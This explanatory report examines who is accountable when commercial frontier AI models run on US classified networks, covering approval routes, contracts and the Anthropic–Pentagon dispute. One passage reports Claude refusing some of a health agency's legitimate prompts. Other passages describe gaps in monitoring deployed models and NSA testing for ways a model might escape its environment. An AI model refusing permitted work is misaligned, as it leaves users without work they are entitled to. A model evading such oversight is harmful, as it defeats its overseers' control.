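# Who is accountable when a commercial frontier AI model runs on a government's classified network

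## What is a classified enclave, and how does a commercial model come to run inside one?

A classified enclave is a computer environment that a government has approved to hold secret or top-secret information and that has no connection to the public internet. American defence and intelligence agencies have used commercial AI models since 2024, and some of those models now run inside such enclaves. They are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the companies that train them (the labs) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

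On the open internet, a lab usually runs its own model, so it can watch how customers use the model, cut off a customer who misuses it, and replace the model overnight. Inside an enclave, the lab may lose some or all of these powers. The agency using the model did not train it and may have obtained it through another contractor. If the model gives an intelligence analyst a badly wrong answer, it is unclear who should have caught the mistake and who is accountable for it.

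Most of the public evidence is American, and a good deal of it comes from one quarrel, between Anthropic and the Pentagon. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Official documents use both names.)

A commercial model enters the enclave as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model without the lab's help. The weights do not change by themselves. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon that a deployed copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, is static and that an update means training a new model to replace the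 old one. A copy in an enclave therefore stays as it was delivered until somebody installs a new one, even if the lab discovers faults in the meantime.

### Networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon uses Impact Levels (ILs) to rate cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the rules, recognises four levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

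| Level | Data the service may hold | How Pentagon users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified information | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that supports military operations | Mostly NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mostly NIPRNet |
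| IL6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, or other approved circuits |

Only the last row describes a classified enclave. For IL6, a cloud company must dedicate an entire, separate infrastructure and may offer the service only under contract to the Pentagon or another federal body. DISA expects this infrastructure to be an "exact or close copy" of what the company sells commercially, which helps explain how a model built for ordinary commercial servers can run there.

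The most heavily used military chatbot service, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it gives Pentagon staff access to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, all approved at IL5. More than 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. That figure does not measure use on secret networks.

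The same announcement, from May 2026, refers to "IL7" networks as well as IL6. DISA's January 2025 guide has no IL7. It stops at SECRET and leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies and the intelligence agencies' cloud services. An older version had a section on clouds beyond level 6, but DISA deleted it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Outsiders can therefore use the guide to look up the security controls for a secret cloud, but not to find out what clearance for IL7 involves.

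### The parties

The lab trains the model and delivers the weights. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Oracle, runs the servers that hold them. An integrator builds the model into the software that people use. Palantir is the most important integrator here. Its Maven Smart System brings AI into the military's analysis of intelligence data, and Claude came into use on classified networks through Maven.

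The integrator may also hold the main contract with the government, in which case the lab's contract is with the integrator rather than with its end customer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described Anthropic's position this way in a March 2026 memo, writing that the terms in force were those of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor".

Before a system goes live, an authorising official, a named person in government, must accept in writing the risk of running it. This acceptance is called an authorization to operate. A commercial cloud service needs two decisions. DISA's official approves the service in general, and an official of the organisation that wants to use it accepts the risk of that particular use. The last party is the user, meaning both that organisation (DISA calls it the "mission owner") and the analyst or officer who uses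 the system.

One company can fill more than one of these roles, as Google does by training Gemini and running a cloud. The roles can also be split among companies. DISA gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's cloud inside a third company's data centre. DISA applies its rules to all three, but holds the company with the Pentagon contract "ultimately responsible for complete compliance", and that company may be an integrator that owns none of the machines. This rule clearly assigns responsibility for security controls, but it does not settle who is accountable when a model on a fully secure server gives a bad answer.

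### How the models got there, 2024 to 2026

Claude was the first of these models to become deeply embedded. Intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that, after an 18-month vetting, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which a company needs to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received approval both for IL4 and IL5 work and under FedRAMP, the government's common security programme for clouds that hold unclassified data.

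On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) presented them as a way to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps somewhat independently. The prototypes that followed became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

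The dispute began that autumn, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the military. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company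 from its sensitive systems. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Other suppliers moved in quickly. OpenAI's amended agreement is dated 27 February, the date of the ultimatum. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX (the parent of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would all deploy AI on its classified networks. The announcement mostly gave the companies permission to deploy. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalising their terms, and the Pentagon gave no starting dates or dollar amounts.

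By September at least two of the replacements were in service. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) described the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's tools as over. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, agreed that the model had "already been replaced" and said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael and Sankar both had reason to describe the change as painless. The security establishment had not entirely given up Anthropic. According to press reports in the spring, the National Security Agency was using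 Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities.

The courts have split because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that a bipartisan group of former officials had since urged that court to reconsider, warning of a threat to "all defense contractors".

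### Three forms of deployment

How much a lab can do about its model after delivery depends mainly on where the safeguards run and who operates them. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Software around the model, called the safety stack, looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists things they will not do with the model. The training stays in the weights wherever they run, but the other two layers depend on the deployment arrangement.

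The model can run as a cloud service in a classified region while the lab keeps running the filters and monitoring around it. Of the ways to run a model in an enclave, this is the closest to ordinary commercial use and gives the lab the most control. Depending on the terms, the lab could adjust a filter, notice a pattern of misuse or refuse a category of request.

OpenAI's agreement is the nearest public example. Under the February amendment, OpenAI places its own engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help government staff install and use the system. A company spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its announced red lines. How far OpenAI can monitor or enforce this from inside the network is unknown, because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety layer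 in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he runs a rival company and wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost its own place. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

**A lab can hand its model to a host or integrator**, delivering the weights for others to run. Claude Gov worked this way, and the lawsuit has made this by far the best documented of the three forms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or its prime contractor. The company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot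 block anything. The usage policy is only a written promise, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

Michael had argued the opposite in the memo justifying the designation, where he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the California ruling, the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic kept a back door and had offered no evidence of one.

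In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic could still access. The model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the refusals and worked with its partners and the government to get the agency a usable model. If Claude Gov had such a problem inside a classified enclave, Anthropic would learn of it only when somebody there reported it.

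**Weights on government hardware.** The government can also run a model on machines it owns, in its own buildings or close to the fighting (the "tactical edge"). Public documents contain little about frontier models in this setting. DISA mentions government-owned cloud services at the tactical edge and allows the government to authorise them itself. In 2025 CDAO listed "Edge Data Mesh nodes" among the platforms that deliver AI models to military users, but did not name the models. There may be no outside cloud host in this arrangement, and the lab keeps at most the rights its contract or licence gives it. If the model is open, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the lab may not even know the military uses it. In May 2026 Michael described open-source AI as "a new effort here at the department".

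### Four meanings of "accountable"

Accountability covers four things, and one company usually has all of them when a product runs on the open internet. Control is the power to change, limit or stop a model. Sight is the ability to know what people ask the model and what it answers. A duty to explain is an obligation to give an account to a superior, a court, a legislature or the public. A duty to pay falls on whoever bears the cost when something fails, whether as compensation to an injured person or as a lost contract.

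In an enclave, the company that sets a model's terms of use may not be able to monitor how the model is used or switch it off. Suppose an analyst had used Claude Gov to search through Americans' private data on a large scale, which Anthropic's terms forbade. The monitoring tool might have given the prompts a high risk score, but Anthropic could not have seen it. Even if Anthropic had learned of the breach some other way, it could not have switched the model off. It would have had to seek a remedy under a contract, possibly one with an integrator that had done nothing wrong.

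A main contractor can also be paid for a service it does not control. Under DISA's rules, it must make sure that every cloud service under its contract keeps its security authorisation. If a subcontractor's service loses that authorisation and the problem is not corrected, the result may be a breach of contract, even if the main contractor does not help run the service.

The duty to explain is the hardest to assign, because people tend to question the company whose name they know. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, and The Intercept reported that he did not know.

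## Who approves the model before it runs, and what do they check?

The lab, the cloud service and the finished system each go through a separate approval, so no single official approves a frontier model from start to finish. Most of the checks concern infrastructure, such as who can log in, how the system encrypts data and how quickly the host patches known flaws. The rules are much vaguer about who should check whether the model gives wrong answers, refuses legitimate requests or takes harmful actions on its own.

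### FedRAMP, the unclassified route

Under FedRAMP, a cloud company goes through one security assessment, and hundreds of agencies can reuse the result instead of each conducting its own. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how this process works and where it stalls.

Under Rev5, the older version of the programme, a company first finds an agency willing to sponsor its service. An independent assessor tests the service against a list of security requirements called controls. The agency reviews the findings, has the company fix problems and signs its own authorization to operate. FedRAMP then does its own review, according to its *Agency Authorization Playbook*. The service is rated Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much damage would follow if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable.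 Some agencies told government auditors that they wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor them because of the cost, which included hiring extra staff.

FedRAMP's approval does not itself permit anyone to use the service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* complains that people inside and outside government had mistaken its authorization for "a blanket risk acceptance". The programme now calls it "certification". Under the agency rules of FedRAMP (2026), each agency must still complete an authorization to operate for its own system. The agency may not require more information from a certified provider than FedRAMP does, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This reduces duplicated paperwork, but an official who wants to make a lab's data on wrong answers a condition of approval may first need the agency's head or a delegate to agree.

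FedRAMP is halfway through a reform called 20x, which replaces long written security plans with measurable evidence that software can read. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. Classes A to D replace the old levels. According to FedRAMP, Class A is a pilot certification, B corresponds to Low and C to Moderate. That leaves D for the most sensitive unclassified work. Applications for A, B and C opened in August 2026, but the June announcement described a Class D pilot as still to come. The new route therefore opened without the class that a service approved at High, such as Claude, would need. FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications until 11 June 2027 and will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028.

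After approval, FedRAMP now requires "ongoing certification". This is broader than "continuous monitoring", which FedRAMP found most people had come to equate with scanning for software vulnerabilities. Providers must report every quarter, give notice of significant changes and report some security incidents within 15 minutes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Existing certifications must follow the new rules from 1 January 2027. The agency that authorized the service should read the quarterly reports, but it must notify FedRAMP only if they raise concerns serious enough that it would probably withdraw its authorization.

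FedRAMP covers only systems that hold unclassified information and are not national security systems, according to its copy of the White House budget office's policy. National security systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. In June 2025, Claude received approvals at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as the highest available for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Those approvals did not allow Claude to handle secret documents.

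### The classified route

A US military command that wants a model on a secret network to summarise intelligence reports follows the Risk Management Framework, a procedure written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework also applies to unclassified systems, but national security systems have their own rules for choosing controls.

1. The command prepares by finding an authorising official with power over this kind of system and learning what that official expects.
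2. It categorises the system by how much harm a leak, a corrupted record or an outage would do.
3. It selects controls. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems.
4. The contractor and the command put the controls in place and document them.
5. An assessor checks them.
6. The authorising official accepts the remaining risk or refuses to.
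7. The command monitors the system for as long as it runs.

The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the rules for national security systems. Its Policy 22 covers risk management for these systems, as a chart by the defence information centre CSIAC (2025) shows. Its Instruction 1253 covers the second and third steps. Since October 2023 the Pentagon has required all its organisations to choose controls from that instruction, even for systems outside national security, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025).

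A system that handles raw intelligence usually needs a second approval, because agencies classify most of that intelligence as sensitive compartmented information, a category with extra access limits that protect sources and methods. A system that handles such data needs authorization from the intelligence community even if a Pentagon official has already signed. The intelligence community grants it under its own directive, Intelligence Community Directive 503, with authority from the chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A few military officials can sign for both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and must answer to both. Carroll expects double approvals to become a more common bottleneck as the military puts more raw intelligence into its systems.

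Finding the right authorizing official can be hard. There is no central directory, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, with different forms and expectations. Programmes therefore go "authorizing official shopping", and Carroll warns that they have an incentive to pick whoever seems to ask for the least paperwork. Carroll found no official benchmarks for how long approval takes, only an internal survey by a cybersecurity firm in which 20 projects took up to 36 months.

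The government vets the lab separately for a facility clearance, looking at matters such as foreign ownership and the people in charge. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency cleared the company after an 18-month vetting. The court later cited this as evidence that the Pentagon had not seen the restrictions as a security risk. The clearance is a judgement about the company, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how often Claude makes mistakes.

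### What the authorising official signs for

An authorization to operate covers a particular system, used by particular people for a particular mission. The same software generally needs a separate authorization when another organisation uses it for something else. Contractors may assess the system, but only a government official may accept the risk. The official can approve a system with conditions and a list of weaknesses to fix.

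The Pentagon's AI guide divides an AI system into the model and the "infrastructure layer", which is the hardware and software that host the model, protect it and watch for attacks. The infrastructure goes through the full framework, and the model goes through a shorter process called "Assess Only". The team scans the model for vulnerabilities, tests it, and records where it came from and what is known about its training. It then adds all this to the infrastructure's file. Adding a new model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, but the authorizing official can require one and should if the risk has changed.

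The cybersecurity guide says authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", meaning the quality of the model's answers, though performance figures should inform their decisions. It sets no performance standard of its own and refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of advice from the Pentagon's AI office. One part of that toolkit, the Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, describes itself as voluntary. The cybersecurity guide is also mostly advice, and each part of the Pentagon can choose how to carry it out as long as it follows the underlying security rules.

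### Who owns the row for model behaviour?

Cloud hosts and their customers divide security work, usually in a table that lists each control and who must carry it out. The customer "inherits" the controls that the host already satisfies. Carroll reports that inherited controls can make up more than 80% of those required for an application designed to run on an approved platform. Palantir's Foundry is one such platform, and it in turn inherits controls from the cloud it runs on.

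A simplified table for an AI system, based on Carroll and on the Department of Defense's guide, might look like this.

| Duty | Who usually carries it |
|---|---|
| Guarding the building and the network boundary | Host or platform |
| Patching shared software and keeping logs | Host or platform |
| Securing the application and setting users' permissions | Customer and its contractor |
| Scanning the model and recording its origin | Customer's technical and security teams |
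| Accepting the remaining security risk | Authorising official |
| Preventing wrong answers, needless refusals and unsafe autonomous actions | Left to each organisation, with voluntary guidance |

The last row differs from the others because a model can fail without a security breach. It can mistake a school for a barracks even on a fully patched server with every user properly logged in. Commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were this kind of failure, since no attacker was involved.

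The two sorts of check overlap. If an AI agent has no permission to delete files or send messages outside the system, its bad decisions do less damage. The Pentagon's guide also lists bias and "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy, among the threats to a model in use. It calls monitoring of performance and security "of utmost importance", but leaves the AI office and system owners to set the thresholds for acceptable performance later. In some cases it lets an authorising official accept the risk of not monitoring at all, provided the official records the reasons.

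In practice, at least for Claude, the Pentagon and the cloud hosts do test behaviour. They run their own evaluations before the Pentagon approves a model for operational use, and repeat them for each replacement model. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute. It means the cloud hosts and the Pentagon were doing the work in the last row, whatever the formal table shows. The court's description includes no results or pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how badly a model would have to perform to fail.

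### New rules, and the tests before ChatGPT's arrival

NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt its control catalogue to AI, with separate ones for chatbots, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* focuses on keeping information confidential, intact and available. ("Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.) At that point the project page had only an annotated outline for predictive AI and no draft for chatbots like ChatGPT. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. Even when finished, the overlays would be a weak basis for requiring tests of a model's judgement.

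In the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress went further and ordered a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the Pentagon's deadlines as June 2026 for forming an assessment team and June 2027 for producing the framework. The team must then assess major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The Pentagon cleared eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks more than a year before the framework's deadline.

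The same act requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its "efficacy, safety, fairness" and lawfulness, Tech Policy Press reports. It also tells the intelligence community to set testing standards for common uses of AI, with the amount of testing based on the risk, according to Lawfare. These provisions come closest to making someone responsible for the last row, because they require agency heads to track performance.

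The launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil shows how models were tested in the meantime. Work on a version for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but the Pentagon launched it on 31 August. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the preparation "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers had to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions, compile the data the model would use and anticipate what people would ask it. DISA built the environment, while the National Security Agency looked for ways an attacker might break into it or the model might get out of it.

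The search for ways the model might escape is the closest thing to a behavioural test in that account. It addresses unsafe autonomous action, but not whether ChatGPT gets a supply figure right. In announcing the launch, the Department of War cited only the IL5 accreditation and did not mention tests of accuracy or refusals. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that this accreditation concerns the environment and the information in it, and does not show which model is more accurate. When GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December 2025, the Department of War attributed the reliability of Gemini's answers to checks against Google Search.

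A press release can leave out tests that took place, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that there were none. A certified "red team" of friendly attackers had already tested both the model and the servers extensively for NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force chatbot, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ*. Officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The Pentagon may well test models more rigorously for classified operations, but ChatGPT's launch doesn't show whether it does.

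### Is the person who signs the accountable person?

There is a good case for holding the authorising official accountable. The official is a named government employee who can refuse to sign, impose conditions or later withdraw approval. No contractor can take over the decision, so if a model fails badly, an investigator would at least know who approved it. Everybody else in the process can blame someone else. Carroll shows this happening over delays, with programme managers blaming the officials' reviews, officials blaming contractors' paperwork and contractors blaming changing requirements.

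The objection is that the official cannot inspect the model he or she is approving. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line as an engineer reads ordinary software. The government conceded in the Anthropic case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which suggests that the others raise the same concern. The official also depends on assessors who, by Carroll's account, rarely combine expertise in the latest commercial software with knowledge of the threats, the mission and the framework. Many of the controls come from a host whose work the official has not personally checked.

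This objection is weaker than it seems, because an authorising official could rely on test results, as doctors rely on trials when they prescribe drugs without a full account of how they work. The California judge noted that the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to reveal drift or hidden bias. But tests only sample a model's behaviour, so it may still fail on a prompt nobody tried. It seems fair to hold the official accountable for approving a system with no test results, ignoring poor results or giving an agent permissions it did not need. It is much less fair to blame the official for one wrong answer from a model that had passed sensible tests.

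Authorising officials answer to their chief information officer under a law that emphasises preventing data breaches. They have long backlogs and little reason to spend a week finding out whether a model summarises intelligence accurately, especially when the Pentagon's guide says they are not responsible for that.

Responsibility for the last row belongs more naturally to the organisation that uses the model, because it chose the task and knows the consequences of a wrong answer. The 2025 guide lets each Pentagon organisation decide how much risk from AI it will tolerate, but it does not require anyone there to sign for the quality of the answers.

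## What do the contracts say, and who is party to them?

A contract could settle much of what the approval rules leave open. The Pentagon could require a lab to test its model for accuracy and report failures, and the lab could bar the Pentagon from certain uses. But outsiders have seen only parts of these contracts, and the lab that trained a model may not be a party to the contract under which an analyst uses it.

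### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are legally binding but are not procurement contracts. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, allows the Pentagon to sign them for prototypes. Each deal must meet one of four conditions, and the easiest for an AI deal is that a "nontraditional" contractor takes a significant part. The Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions* defines that as a company that has gone at least a year without a defence contract under the full federal cost-accounting rules. The other three conditions are that all the main participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, that outside money covers a third of the cost, and that a senior official finds exceptional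 circumstances.

In this law, "prototype" is a broad term that includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot with millions of ordinary customers can count as a prototype when the military starts using it. An amendment to OpenAI's prototype deal allowed its model to run on classified networks. Staff could therefore rely on the model for real intelligence work under an agreement meant for trials.

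Laws that cover only procurement contracts generally do not apply to prototype OTAs, as the Pentagon explained in the Federal Register in 2003. The biggest exemption is from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying things. *The Federal Government's "Other Transaction" Authority* (Vadiee and Garland, 2018) also lists exemptions from the Cost Accounting Standards, the Competition in Contracting Act, and the Truth in Negotiations Act, which makes contractors disclose their costs when negotiating a price. According to the Defense Acquisition University, officials must still obey spending law and the Procurement Integrity Act, and must use competition as far as practicable. A company can also challenge an OTA that it thinks an agency has misused, though by narrower routes than usual.

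It matters for accountability that the FAR doesn't apply, because the FAR supplies default terms. Someone who has never seen a particular FAR contract can still make a good guess at its disputes clause. In an OTA, the two sides negotiate that clause, so if it is redacted, outsiders have little basis for guessing its terms.

This flexibility can favour either side. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman compares the ways the government buys AI. When an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software licence usually gets the terms of that licence. Full negotiation under the FAR gives an agency the most room to write its own terms, but is slow. In an OTA, a lab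 can ask for restrictions and the Pentagon for broad rights, and the result depends on who wants the deal more. Tillipman points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products.

If the Pentagon chose a lab competitively and the lab successfully completes the prototype, officials can give it the production deal without inviting its rivals to bid, even if the original request for proposals never mentioned production. If the production deal will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress's defence committees. The production deal can be another OTA or an ordinary contract. If it is an ordinary contract, many of the FAR protections missing from the prototype OTA apply, so the rights of both sides may change without the analyst noticing.

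Congress gets less notice of the prototypes themselves. Officials must tell it in advance only if they expect a project to cost more than $500 million, and the lab deals are well below that. Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examine the records, but there are exceptions and the Pentagon can waive the requirement.

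The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype other transaction agreements (OTAs) in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, but does not know how many led to production. Pentagon officials acknowledged in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that they have less oversight of contractors' costs under OTAs than under standard contracts. The headline values of the AI deals are only ceilings. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had committed $2 million of OpenAI's possible $200 million.

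### Who has a contract with whom?

Suppose Palantir has a contract with the Pentagon and a separate licence from Anthropic to put Claude inside Maven. The licence binds Palantir to Anthropic's usage policy, but the policy binds the Pentagon only if Palantir has put matching terms into their contract. Otherwise, a Pentagon analyst could use Claude in a way Anthropic forbids without the Pentagon breaching any contract, and Anthropic could seek a contractual remedy only from Palantir.

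Anthropic also had a direct other transaction agreement (OTA) with the Pentagon for building prototypes. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) warns that a lab's direct agreement may not fully determine how people use its model in the field, because an integrator's commercial agreement can carry different rights and remedies. The documents released so far come from the Pentagon's direct deals with the four labs and do not show which of Anthropic's terms Palantir passed on.

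It is also unclear which contract governs the use of ChatGPT, one of Claude's replacements in Maven. OpenAI has published some terms of its direct agreement with the Pentagon, but those terms may not apply if Palantir supplies ChatGPT to Maven under a separate licence.

An OTA can also let the government give a lab's prototype to another contractor as "government-furnished equipment". The lab would then have a contract with the Pentagon but might have none with the integrator building the system. If the integrator connected the model to bad data, the lab would probably have to raise the problem with the Pentagon.

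A lab with no direct contract could lose its government work because of the government's policies, but it has no direct way to enforce its own. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

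### What the released papers contain

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages covering the July 2025 deals and later amendments. The four labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four deals provide for the labs and the Pentagon to share information. The Pentagon can give the labs test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Under its deal, Google also reports on how adversaries use AI and leads seminars on "responsible AI".

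The contracts also require the labs to take part in "risk forecasting". The stated reason is that the labs can see the next wave of models coming and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Engineers and policy staff from the labs join military officials in tabletop exercises to work through imagined scenarios.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the labs have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She thinks their forecasts have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers. Her objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to get independent assessments as well, but it still makes sense to ask the labs, since they know most about unreleased models. A more basic limitation of the provision as a tool of accountability is that it concerns the risks of future models. A lab could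 comply fully without ever telling the Pentagon that the model already installed had given bad answers.

Critics have also pointed to the contracts' mention of "autonomous systems", one of the areas in which all four labs agreed to refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase shows that the labs expected to work on military autonomy, but it does not prove that any lab had agreed to weapons that choose their own targets, because an autonomous system could also be a supply drone or a program that defends a network.

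The amendments added new deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. OpenAI's February amendment lets its embedded engineers work in "theatre components", close to operations, as well as at combatant commands. In September, the amendment was still the only classified-network agreement the government had released, so outsiders could not compare its redacted "System Oversight" section with the equivalent terms in the agreements of OpenAI's rivals.

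Even the released OpenAI documents may not show the final contract terms. A government lawyer first confirmed that one document was the signed contract, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. After OpenAI denied agreeing to the document's wording on "minimal refusal rates", the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

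### Where "all lawful uses" came from

The "any lawful use" clause behind the Anthropic dispute became official policy on 9 January 2026. In an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put this standard language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", where a model does not quite do what people want.

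The government has a reasonable case for this clause. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a company's usage policy has no democratic authority. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object halfway through. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also told reporters it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

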